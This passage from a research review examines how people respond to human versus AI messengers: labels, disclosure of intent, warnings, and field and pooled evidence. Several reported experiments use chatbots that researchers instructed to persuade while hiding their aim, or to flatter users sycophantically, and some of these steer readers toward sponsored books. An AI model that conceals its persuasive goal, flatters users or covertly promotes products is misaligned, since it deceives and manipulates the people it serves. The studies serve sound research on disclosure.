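The AI label did 1.04 points worse than the human label. This could be chance, but the gap was 3.13 points among older people. The AI label also did not lower perceived accuracy, which conflicts with the results for headlines and for the article on basic income. The word "expert" may have offset readers' usual doubts about AI, and the design cannot separate the two effects. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers had few mistakes to blame on the AI.

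### Persuasion in live conversation

A chatbot can tailor its arguments to each person, which could make the AI label matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. A chatbot running GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers introduced the chatbot either as an AI or as an "expert", which many participants took to mean a human.

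Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. In the expert group, 45% of people wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind.

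*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure and found a different result. Its 554 participants, who viewed the COVID-19 vaccine negatively, discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when the researchers called the chatbot an AI and by 13 when they called it a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better because people might feel less judged by a machine, but participants found the "AI" less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

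The gap may be smaller than it looks because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human group, but made no equivalent exclusion from the AI group. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, including them would have reduced the human group's average fall from 13 points to about 11. If they had not changed their minds at all, the average would have been about 9. The exclusions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they could explain most of it.

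The remaining difference could come from the topic, since people may care more who is talking to them about their health than about the assassination of President Kennedy. It could also come from growing distrust of chatbots between the two studies. The conversation worked under both labels, and telling people they were talking to an AI at most reduced its effect.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

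Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with intent disclosure, telling people what a messenger's operators have set it up to achieve. They recruited 1,500 British adults in July 2026, days before a European duty to disclose chatbots took effect. Each participant rated their opinion of one of 60 policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for two to six turns, and then rated their opinion again.

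The chatbot ran on the model GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for the proposal on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The researchers varied only what appeared around the conversation:

- The control group saw no disclosure.
- The label group saw a card reading "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner during it.
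- The intent group saw the same label, and its card also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

The chatbot's server had no information about which card each person had seen, so the chatbot could not adjust its arguments. Opinions moved towards the proposal by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the intent group.

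Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect of the label within 3.7 points as negligible, and their test ruled out a larger one in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. It probably made little difference because it gave them no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the control group, 29.5% said they remembered a label, although none had appeared.

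The quoted instructions gave people new information, and people reacted much as the theory of persuasion knowledge predicts. Compared with the label group, they were more aware that somebody had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their heads, and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder. They were not measurably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so the weaker effect did not come from people leaving early.

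People who had seen the campaign's instructions also found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had no such effect. The label's lack of effect seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that people who disclose using AI lose trust even when others already know about it. Perhaps this is because students expect a professor to read their essays, while few people expect a campaign to provide a human for every chat.

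The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. The order to conceal its aim may account for most of the reduction, and a chatbot with honest instructions would have no such order to disclose. The effect of disclosure may also fade as people get used to such notices. The chatbot still moved opinions by 6.3 points among people who could see its instructions.

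In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction of the misconception from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a drop of 28%. People who read that version also wrote more and argued more.

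ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold, so people who were warned kept more of their misconceptions. Such warnings make people harder to persuade, which helps them only if the chatbot is wrong or working against their interests.

### Warnings about flattery

A fuller warning does not always weaken a chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In a live chat, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Each person saw no banner, a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", or one of two warnings. Both warnings included the sentence "It may agree with and validate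 you even when you are wrong", and one added that this harms relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no measurable effect. Compared with no banner, the warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and its perceived objectivity (d = −0.11 for both). But people still felt about as sure that they had been in the right, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

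The results don't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect that would interest them, and each warning could plausibly have reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.19 or 0.20. Even so, the results differ greatly from those for the campaign chatbot. One difference between the studies is that Ibrahim and colleagues warned of something the chatbot "may" do, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted what the campaign chatbot was about to do. People also had little reason to argue with a chatbot that took their side, whereas the campaign chatbot pressed a view on them that they could dispute.

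### Sponsored recommendations by a chat assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary recommender. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a real catalogue. The software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so someone who ignored promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chat assistants ran on five leading models, which gave similar results.

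The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The last column gives the average share of each person's named books that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no steering as zero.

| How people chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
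| Chat, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The increase came from the instruction to persuade, since the neutral chat assistant did not significantly outperform the search page. The assistants told to persuade praised sponsored books, linked them to the reader's stated tastes, and added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant talked down the alternatives more, but the researchers did not assign these tactics, so the link may not be causal.

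The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and the labels, but this could be chance, because the published margins of error allow for a drop of about 12 points or no drop. The comparison is also weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers ran the labelled version as a separate study about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

Even a 12-point drop would leave the persuasive chat far ahead of the search page. Labels of this kind disclose that a seller has paid for a book's promotion, and the warning added that the chatbot would promote some products, but neither disclosed how the chatbot would do so. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside one thriller may discount the praise for it, but has no reason to doubt the lukewarm description of a neighboring thriller.

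After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions, including the one in which people had seen the labels all along. It fell by 1.2 points among people who had used the search page, which could be chance.

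## Field experiments, usage data and surveys

The readers who chose e-books knew they were taking part in research. In a field experiment, researchers change what the users of a working service see, usually without telling them. The users are looking for a job, an article or a car, and the researchers count what they click on or buy. But the researchers seldom learn what people thought of the source, or whether they noticed it.

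### A job email from an algorithm or an employer

For *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) worked with a platform that offers short paid projects to students at an American university. They emailed 4,534 students, encouraging each to apply for one of eight jobs. About a third of the emails credited the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, a third credited the employer, and a third gave no source.

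Both descriptions were true. The employer chose keywords for each job, such as "Data Analytics Engineering", and a search found the students whose LinkedIn profiles contained them. Since the employer and the software had each played a part, the researchers could name either one without deceiving anybody. ("AI" is a generous name for a keyword search, and some students may have imagined something more elaborate.)

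Of the students, 8.2% clicked on the link to the job. The AI label lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points compared with naming no source, while the employer label changed it by 0.1 points. Students seem to assume that an employer has picked them unless told otherwise. Among the 41% who opened the email, 20% clicked, and the AI label lowered that rate by 6.1 points.

The introduction to the 2023 draft gives the effect as "28 percent (8.2 percentage points)". The 8.2 is a misprint, since 8.2% is the average click rate and the drop was 2.3 points, or 28% of that average. The average includes the students who saw the AI label, so 28% is not the drop from the group that saw no source. The published figures imply that about 8.9% clicked when the email gave no source and 6.6% when it named the algorithm, a drop of 26%. That is roughly 133 clicks against 100, in groups of about 1,500 students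 each. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time.

The effect varied by job, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The AI label lowered the result by 6.5 points for a strategy job and 5.7 for a video job, but had no effect for a programming job that the researchers offered to 1,589 students. They offered one of the other jobs to only 59 people.

Bana and Boudreau consider three reasons why students might avoid an AI match: they might dislike algorithms, expect the match to be poor, or expect more competition. An employer who picks candidates by hand probably writes to a few, while one using software can write to thousands. If a student expects 20 equally good applicants for one place, the chance of getting it is 5%, and with 100 applicants it is 1%. Such a student could ignore the email even while thinking the algorithm is an excellent judge, which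 is how the inference account would explain the drop.

To test the second reason, the researchers asked employers which fields of study suited each job. The AI label put off students in those fields about as much as other students, so the draft rejects the idea that students thought the AI's matches were worse. This test is weak, because the students never saw the employers' lists, and a student well suited to a job can still doubt the software.

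A later version of the paper, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, has a sample of 4,562 jobseekers and finds participation about one-quarter lower under the AI label than in either of the other groups. The main result holds, but this version attributes the drop to jobseekers' expectations about competition, the information the AI uses and the quality of the match, an explanation the draft had ruled out.

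The two versions also describe students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) differently. In the 2023 draft, the AI label lowered clicks by 1.5 points among the 2,649 STEM students and by 4.8 points among the 1,501 students in other fields. Bana and Boudreau took this as a sign of algorithm aversion among people who understand algorithms less, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In the later version, the link between jobseekers' expectations and their responses was strongest among STEM students, who presumably know AI better.

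Both descriptions could be accurate. An AI match might make STEM students much more interested in some jobs and much less interested in others, depending on what it implies about each job, so that their average response hardly changes. But readers of the draft alone would conclude that ignorance of algorithms drives the effect, while readers of the later version alone would conclude that knowledge does. An email that also gave the number of students invited would help settle the matter. If the AI label still reduced clicks, competition could not be the whole explanation.

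According to the later version, the answer affects how long the drop will last. Dislike of AI may fade as people get used to it, but an expectation of more rivals may persist as long as AI actually brings more rivals.

### Other readers or similar articles

A caption can also increase clicks. For *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, Gai and Klesse (2019) worked with a media company that sends social science articles to its subscribers on WeChat, and compared captions that mention other users with captions that mention similar items. Neither kind names a human expert. Like the filtering labels that Liao and colleagues tested in the laboratory, the captions describe different parts of one process.

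Every weekday for 31 days, the company placed two old, little-read articles at the end of that day's headline article, where only people who had read that far would see them. One appeared under "People who like this article also like" and the other under "More analyses of scientific research". Gai and Klesse randomly assigned the captions to the articles. They calculated the click rate by dividing each old article's new reads by the number of people who had read the headline article.

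The click rate was 0.72% under the caption about people and 0.51% under the caption about similar articles, or about 22 clicks against 15 for a headline article with 3,000 readers. But some readers might not have wanted to read more about scientific research that day, so fourteen months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 66 new articles and the vaguer caption "Similar to this article". The caption about people again had the higher rate, 1.25% against 1.06%.

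The second result is much less secure than the first. The researchers left out one article with an unusually high click rate from each experiment (19% in the first, 24% in the second). Including the article widens the gap in the first experiment, where it had the caption about people, but removes the gap in the second, where it had the caption about similar articles. The second result also depends on an adjustment for the year the company first published each article. Without that adjustment, the click rates are 1.01% and 0.88%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .075).

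Both problems arise because Gai and Klesse had no data on individual readers and randomized articles instead. With about 30 articles under each caption, one unusually popular article can outweigh the effect of the captions. They also counted each article's reads at four points over two weeks, but their statistical model allowed only for differences between days, not for repeated counts of the same article. This omission probably makes both results look more certain than they are.

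In a follow-up survey, 780 subscribers each read one of the two captions from the first experiment and rated what it implied. Both groups agreed about equally that the recommendation was based on similar articles (4.83 and 4.82 out of 6). Those who read the caption about people agreed somewhat more that it was also based on readers with similar tastes (4.38 against 4.18). Gai and Klesse argue that mentioning other users gives people a second reason to expect to like the item.

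If they are right, the caption should fail when people doubt that those users share their tastes. The researchers tested this in four online experiments with American participants:

- Among 403 people browsing paintings, the caption about people raised the click rate by 7.8 percentage points for those who never visit art museums. It made no reliable difference for those who visit often.
- When people were browsing novels, the caption helped only if they found the first book attractive. "Customers who viewed this book also viewed" is no recommendation if you dislike the book.
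- Participants aged 25 or over saw that the other customers were mostly 18 to 24. Their intention to click was 0.89 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than under "Similar to this item".
- When nearly all the people who liked a book were of the other gender, the click rate was 6.6 points lower than under the caption about similar books.

The WeChat subscribers were an unusually favourable audience because they had chosen the same specialised publication and had just read an article to the end, so they had good reason to think other readers were like them. Gai and Klesse also suspect the advantage would be smaller for products that people judge mainly on quality, such as laptops.

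### Sales calls from a machine

The job label reduced clicks by about a quarter, but disclosing a machine source had a much larger effect in one sales experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

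The same software made the calls with and without the disclosure, so the drop was not due to a difference in sales skill. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended their calls sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity later in the call, and among customers with experience of AI.

This result is now historical, because the customers took these calls years before the release of ChatGPT, when a machine that could hold a sales conversation probably surprised many of them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study of July 2026, by contrast, nearly everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, with or without a label. The 79.7% figure is still a reasonable warning about cases where people believe they are talking to a human and learn otherwise, which can happen on the telephone even now.

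A later telephone experiment found a much smaller loss from disclosure. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform to calls from a voice chatbot that offered them loads. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Drivers may mind less than bank customers because they want the work and can judge a load by its price and route, whether a person or a chatbot calls. The outcomes also differ, since responding to a call is a much smaller commitment than buying a financial product.

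Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot human habits of speech, such as interjections and filler words. This raised the probability of a response by 5.6%, conversation length by 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%. These features still improved results when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. The drivers reacted to human cues from something they knew was not human, as the computers-as-social-actors theory would predict.

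The pattern reverses in social media advertising. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, in which disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced link clicks and views of at least three seconds, especially for the most realistic influencers. An online follow-up traced the reduction to violated expectations. Viewers learn something from the label if they mistook a realistic face for a real person, but not if they were looking at an obvious cartoon. Human-like speech softened the effect of disclosure at the start of the call for the truck drivers, whereas a human-like picture made the disclosure more of a shock.

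Disclosing AI use can also affect people's willingness to pay for somebody's work. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports that AI-involved projects raised 39.8% less money from 23.9% fewer backers after Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site for creative projects, began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Kickstarter did not assign disclosure at random. Backers were also judging the creator rather than a recommendation, so the result is closer to Schilke and Reimann's findings on trust than to a messenger effect.

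### More appointments and fewer purchases

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tracked what buyers did after the first click. They ran their experiment from November 2024 to August 2025 with 152,634 users of an Asian site that sells cars at an average price of about $62,000. Most users saw a summary of other customers' reviews on each car's page, while one group saw no summary. The researchers varied whether the summary included weaknesses as well as strengths, and whether it had an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label.

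Each of the seven groups had between 21,153 and 22,571 users.

| Summary and label | Appointments with a dealer | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, "Human Editor" | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, "AI" | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only, "Human Editor" | 1,905 | 110 |
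| Strengths only, "AI" | 1,768 | 87 |

On a balanced summary, the AI label raised appointments per user by about 19% compared with no label, and roughly halved purchases. A researcher would have reported algorithm appreciation from the appointments alone and aversion from the purchases alone.

Choi and colleagues think both results arise because users assume that an AI has worked through all the reviews, and so take the whole summary more seriously. In their account, the strengths persuade users to see a dealer, and the weaknesses put them off when they are about to spend $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation, since a machine's advantage in reading reviews grows with their number. But the researchers did not ask users what they believed about the AI.

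If this explanation is correct, sales fell because the label made people believe a warning, not because of distrust, and some of those who didn't buy may have been right not to. It would also explain why the label did not reduce purchases when the summary mentioned only strengths (87 with the AI label, 85 without). The presentation describes AI disclosure as boosting purchases in that case, but two extra sales out of more than 21,000 users are no evidence of a boost over an unlabelled summary.

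The gap between 38 and 70 purchases is larger than chance would usually produce, but it depends on a few dozen buyers, and comparing several groups on two outcomes makes a chance difference more likely. The "Human Editor" label did best on purchases with both kinds of summary, though its lead over the unlabelled balanced summary is not quite statistically significant.

### Editors, algorithms and friends that choose different things

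Companies more often test whether a machine selects better than a person than whether people respond differently to a human or machine label. Such experiments are larger and more realistic than most label studies, but they don't isolate the label's effect, because people see different items depending on who or what selected them.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment with a German news site that had over 20 million visitors a month. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly showed one of two versions of its homepage on each visit. In one, editors ordered all the articles. In the other, an algorithm filled the fourth position with the article it predicted the visitor was most likely to read, out of roughly 80 that editors had put on the page. The first three positions were the same in both versions, and visitors did not know about the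 experiment.

Across all visits, the algorithm's choice got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors' choice. In a comparison of each person's visits with that person's other visits, it got about 4% more. The results differ partly because about a fifth of the sample consists of people who visited only once, and they do not affect the second comparison. The algorithm had no history for those visitors and could only choose what was popular with others.

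The algorithm's performance depended heavily on a visitor's history. The editors did better with people who had visited up to three times, and the algorithm pulled ahead at about five visits. By 50 visits it earned 18.5% more clicks than the editors, and more data after that added little. It also did worse than the editors on days with surprising news, and during one week when a coding error cut off its supply of fresh personal data. In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editors and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%.

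None of this is a messenger effect, because the site didn't tell readers whether an editor or an algorithm had chosen the fourth article. If it had put "Chosen by our editors" above one version and "Picked for you" above the other, a difference in clicks could have come from the articles, the captions or both. Suppose the algorithm's articles earned 4% more clicks but its caption reduced clicks by 6%. The algorithm's version would get about 2% fewer clicks, and the site might conclude that its algorithm was worse than its editors at choosing articles.

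Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, came closer to separating the effect of the source from the effect of the content. They randomly divided 2,141,267 WeChat users into three groups for two weeks. One group received articles chosen by an algorithm, the second received articles shared by their contacts with the contacts' endorsements shown, and the third received shared articles with the endorsements hidden. The algorithm group differs from the others in both what people saw and who chose it. The second and third groups differ only in whether people knew that friends liked the article, so comparing them isolates the effect of a source.

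The researchers wanted to know whether people would read about unfamiliar topics. Articles from friends were about 1.3% more likely to be on topics new to the user. Yet the articles people opened were 2.82% more likely to be on a new topic in the algorithm group than in the group with hidden endorsements. Showing the endorsements raised that likelihood by only 0.68%. Seeing a friend's name therefore made people slightly more willing to read about new topics, but a better choice of article had about four times as much effect. The comparison is approximate because the platform showed algorithmic choices to users who had read everything their friends had shared.

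All groups preferred familiar topics, so neither the algorithm nor the endorsements removed that preference. On the German site, the algorithm narrowed what people read, and more so with repeated visits. The two experiments measured variety differently and compared the algorithm with different alternatives, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They show that a platform cannot judge a selector by clicks alone.

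### What people say and what they do

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about editors, friends and AI, and to cover far more countries than an experiment can. The largest regular survey about news is the *Digital News Report*, for which YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026 (Reuters Institute, 2026).

Trust in news was 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015, according to the University of Oxford. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Social media and video networks became the most common source of online news, used by 54% of people. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that television reached 52% and news organisations' own sites and apps reached 51%.

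Software decides much of what appears in a social media feed, so more than half of the people surveyed get some of their news through a machine's selection. That doesn't mean they prefer a machine to an editor, because people open these apps to see friends or pass the time and come across news while they are there. Each post also has a second messenger, the journalist, celebrity or friend whose name is on it.

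The contrast between trust and use is clearer for chatbots. Of the people who actively use them for news, 44% say they trust AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Many people therefore use a source that they do not say they trust. Comparing the 44% with the 37% does not show that people trust chatbots more than newspapers, because the 44% covers only people who chose to use a chatbot for news, which leaves out those who distrust chatbots most.

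In the 2025 survey, people expected AI to make news cheaper but less trustworthy (YouGov, 2025). *Digital News Report 2025* (Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on how audiences think about personalised news. According to a summary by the technology company ATC, one finding was that people were more interested in adjusting the format and style of news than in adjusting which stories they see.

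On the German homepage, regular readers clicked more on stories that software had selected for them. The survey covered different people and was seven years apart from the homepage data, but both results could be true of one person. Somebody can click on another football story and still want an editor to make sure that they hear about an election. Because clicks record which headline appealed to people that morning rather than what arrangement they would like, a preference for editors may be sincere even if it doesn't appear in clicks.

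Survey respondents also imagine a messenger without knowing how well it performs. Even after a direct conversation, stated preferences may not match behavior. Maier and colleagues' participants preferred the AI adviser but donated about the same amount. Stated preferences can also mislead in the other direction. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Professional recruiters had forecast that AI interviews would do worse, but the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers.

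BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market*, a bank's commentary on the experiment, reports that 78% of applicants preferred the AI interviewer. This need not conflict with Bana and Boudreau's finding that students shied away from an AI that recommended a job. An email that credits an algorithm may lead students to expect many rivals, while an applicant who is already being considered may care more that the interviewer is available at any hour and asks everyone the same questions. The AI interviews also drew out more job-relevant information than the human ones, so their success reflects how the AI conducted them as well as what applicants thought of it.

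## Pooled analyses and where the kinds of evidence disagree

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on human and machine sources, and a reader could pick a few of them to support almost any conclusion. A meta-analysis combines all the studies that meet stated criteria. Researchers convert each result to a common scale, such as d, and calculate an average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

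Suppose one study of film captions finds d = −0.40 with a standard error of 0.10 (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result), and a smaller study finds d = 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the standard error, which gives weights of 100 and 25:

(100 × −0.40 + 25 × 0.10) / (100 + 25) = −0.30

This calculation assumes that both studies estimate the same true effect. If one tested a critic's caption and the other a caption about fellow viewers, the true effects probably differ. A random-effects model allows for this by adding the variance of the true effects to each study's own variance. If the variance of the true effects is 0.25, the weights become 3.8 and 3.4, and the average becomes −0.16.

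When true effects vary this much, the average is a poor guide to what a new study will find, so researchers can report a prediction interval alongside the confidence interval. The confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average, and the prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new study would probably lie. More studies narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval still reflects real differences between studies.

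### A small average and a wide spread

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from studies of consumers' responses to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people slightly preferred humans (d = −0.21, confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). The 95% prediction interval ran from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of comparisons favour the machine.

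Part of this spread depends on whether researchers compared the machine with an expert or a non-expert. The average was −0.27 against experts and 0.01 against non-experts. Experts were the benchmark for 81% of the effects, so the overall average mostly describes machines against experts. If researchers had used the two benchmarks equally often, the overall average would have been about −0.13.

The average was also more negative for machines with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than for those with limited autonomy (−0.05). Li, Lai and Wang (2025) found a similar difference in *From Tools to Agents*, which pooled 287 effects from 119,358 people and had an overall average of −0.15. Their figures imply averages of roughly −0.06 for AI that gives non-binding advice and −0.23 for AI that acts with little or no human intervention. Most recommender systems only advise, though a site that starts the next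 film by itself is closer to the second kind.

In the pooled analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, describing the machine as better than the human reduced the preference for humans to −0.11, an estimate that could be zero. When the description said that the two performed equally well, the average was still −0.23. The credibility theory can explain this remaining preference only if participants doubted the description or thought the machine was less honest.

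The average effect was −0.38 in experiments where each participant saw both sources and −0.19 where each saw only one. Seeing both invites a comparison. Similarly, AI-written host profiles lost trust when people thought they were looking at a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. But Li and colleagues found no such difference between designs.

All these contrasts are correlational, even though most of the individual studies are experiments. Research teams chose their own benchmarks, and those that chose an expert may also have studied different tasks. The contrast between benchmarks is better supported than the others because Mazzù and colleagues changed only the description of the human and also found that the preference reversed. Their third experiment did not repeat that result, however.

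### Do effects shrink in realistic settings?

Zehnle and colleagues claim that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Their separate comparisons give this little support.

| Less realistic | More realistic | Average d, less realistic | Average d, more realistic | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the field | In the field | −0.21 | −0.25 | .80 |
| Text only | Richer presentation | −0.20 | −0.26 | .68 |
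| No incentive to answer carefully | Incentive | −0.22 | −0.16 | .54 |
| No measure of behaviour | Behaviour measured | −0.23 | −0.14 | .29 |

In two rows, the more realistic studies found a smaller preference for humans, and in the other two they found a larger one. All four differences could be due to chance. A measure that combined several aspects of realism might show a trend, but only 21 of the 440 effects come from the field, too few to show that people stop preferring humans once they use a real service.

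### The Capability-Personalization Framework

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which studies find aversion and which find appreciation. Under their Capability-Personalization Framework, people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personalization. Otherwise, they prefer humans.

One meta-analysis pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's context and how much the task needed personalization. Where AI seemed capable and the task needed little personalization, the average effect was d = 0.27 in favour of AI. In other contexts, it was d = −0.50, against AI.

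The researchers also calculated separate averages for the four combinations after removing eight extreme effects:

| | AI seems more capable | AI seems less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization seems unnecessary | 0.27 (106 effects) | −0.47 (92 effects) |
| Personalization seems necessary | −0.43 (27 effects) | −0.36 (181 effects) |

MIT Sloan's examples are sales forecasting for the top left cell and film recommendation for the bottom left. On this account, people resist a film recommender even when it is as good as a person, because they want a choice tailored to them. The bottom left cell is therefore the most relevant to recommender systems, but it has the fewest effects, only 27.

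The framework explains much but not all of the spread. Even in the top left cell, an 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies there should still find a preference for humans. When Qin and colleagues replaced capability and personalization with ratings of how analytical and how emotional each task was, they could not predict where people would prefer AI. This suggests that capability and personalization capture something that a simple division into rational and emotional tasks misses.

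The test is somewhat circular, because coders who share the general public's opinions will rate AI as capable in the same contexts where participants trusted it. The result then shows only that people prefer AI where people think it is better, which is a weaker claim than one based on AI's measured performance.

The framework also conflicts with the view of Longoni and colleagues that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh people's resistance to medical AI. Sorting contexts into "more capable" and "less capable" cannot settle the disagreement, because it treats slight and large advantages alike. An experiment could settle it by raising a film recommender's stated hit rate step by step until people chose it over a critic.

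Other pooled evidence on matters of taste is mixed. Zehnle and colleagues found average effects of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Resistance was weaker when the AI took account of a person's unique characteristics (−0.13 against −0.24), as the theory of uniqueness neglect predicts, but this difference could also be due to chance. By contrast, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, found that algorithms fared clearly better relative to humans in practical contexts than in pleasurable ones, which supports the word-of-machine effect.

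### Attitudes and behaviour

The pooled analyses disagree most about whether people respond more favourably to machines in their behaviour than in their opinions. Gelbrich and colleagues pooled 943 effects from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing roles, and concluded that customers may be sceptical of machines but choose and buy from them as they would from people. Their correlations convert to an overall d of about −0.26, and the table gives their other results in the same form.

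| Pooled analysis | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gelbrich and colleagues | −0.39 towards the machine, −0.15 towards the company | −0.03 to −0.08, all possibly zero |
| Li and colleagues | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | −0.31 for feelings, −0.11 for judgements such as competence | −0.22 |

The gap Li and colleagues found between attitudes and behaviour widened after adjustment for other differences between studies, with behaviour 0.27 less favourable to AI than attitudes. Qin and colleagues also found a stronger preference for AI in attitudes than in behaviour.

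Much of the conflict comes from what researchers count as behaviour. Li and colleagues include intentions to use AI, while Gelbrich and colleagues report intentions separately, with averages of −0.44 towards the machine and −0.24 towards the company. Combining Gelbrich and colleagues' results for intentions and behaviours, weighted by the number of effects, gives about −0.21, which is close to Li and colleagues' −0.17. The two analyses may therefore differ mainly in how they define behaviour.

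The claim that customers buy from machines as readily as from people is also less certain than it sounds. It is based on 24 effects for behaviour towards a company, and the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.18. That range includes the overall preference for humans found by Zehnle and colleagues.

Two further analyses suggest that people resist machine advice more when they have to decide whether to accept it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders rated human and AI content about equally, but decision-makers preferred human advice, which the researchers call the "human superiority effect". This preference was weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives, which fits the earlier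 finding that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was somebody else.

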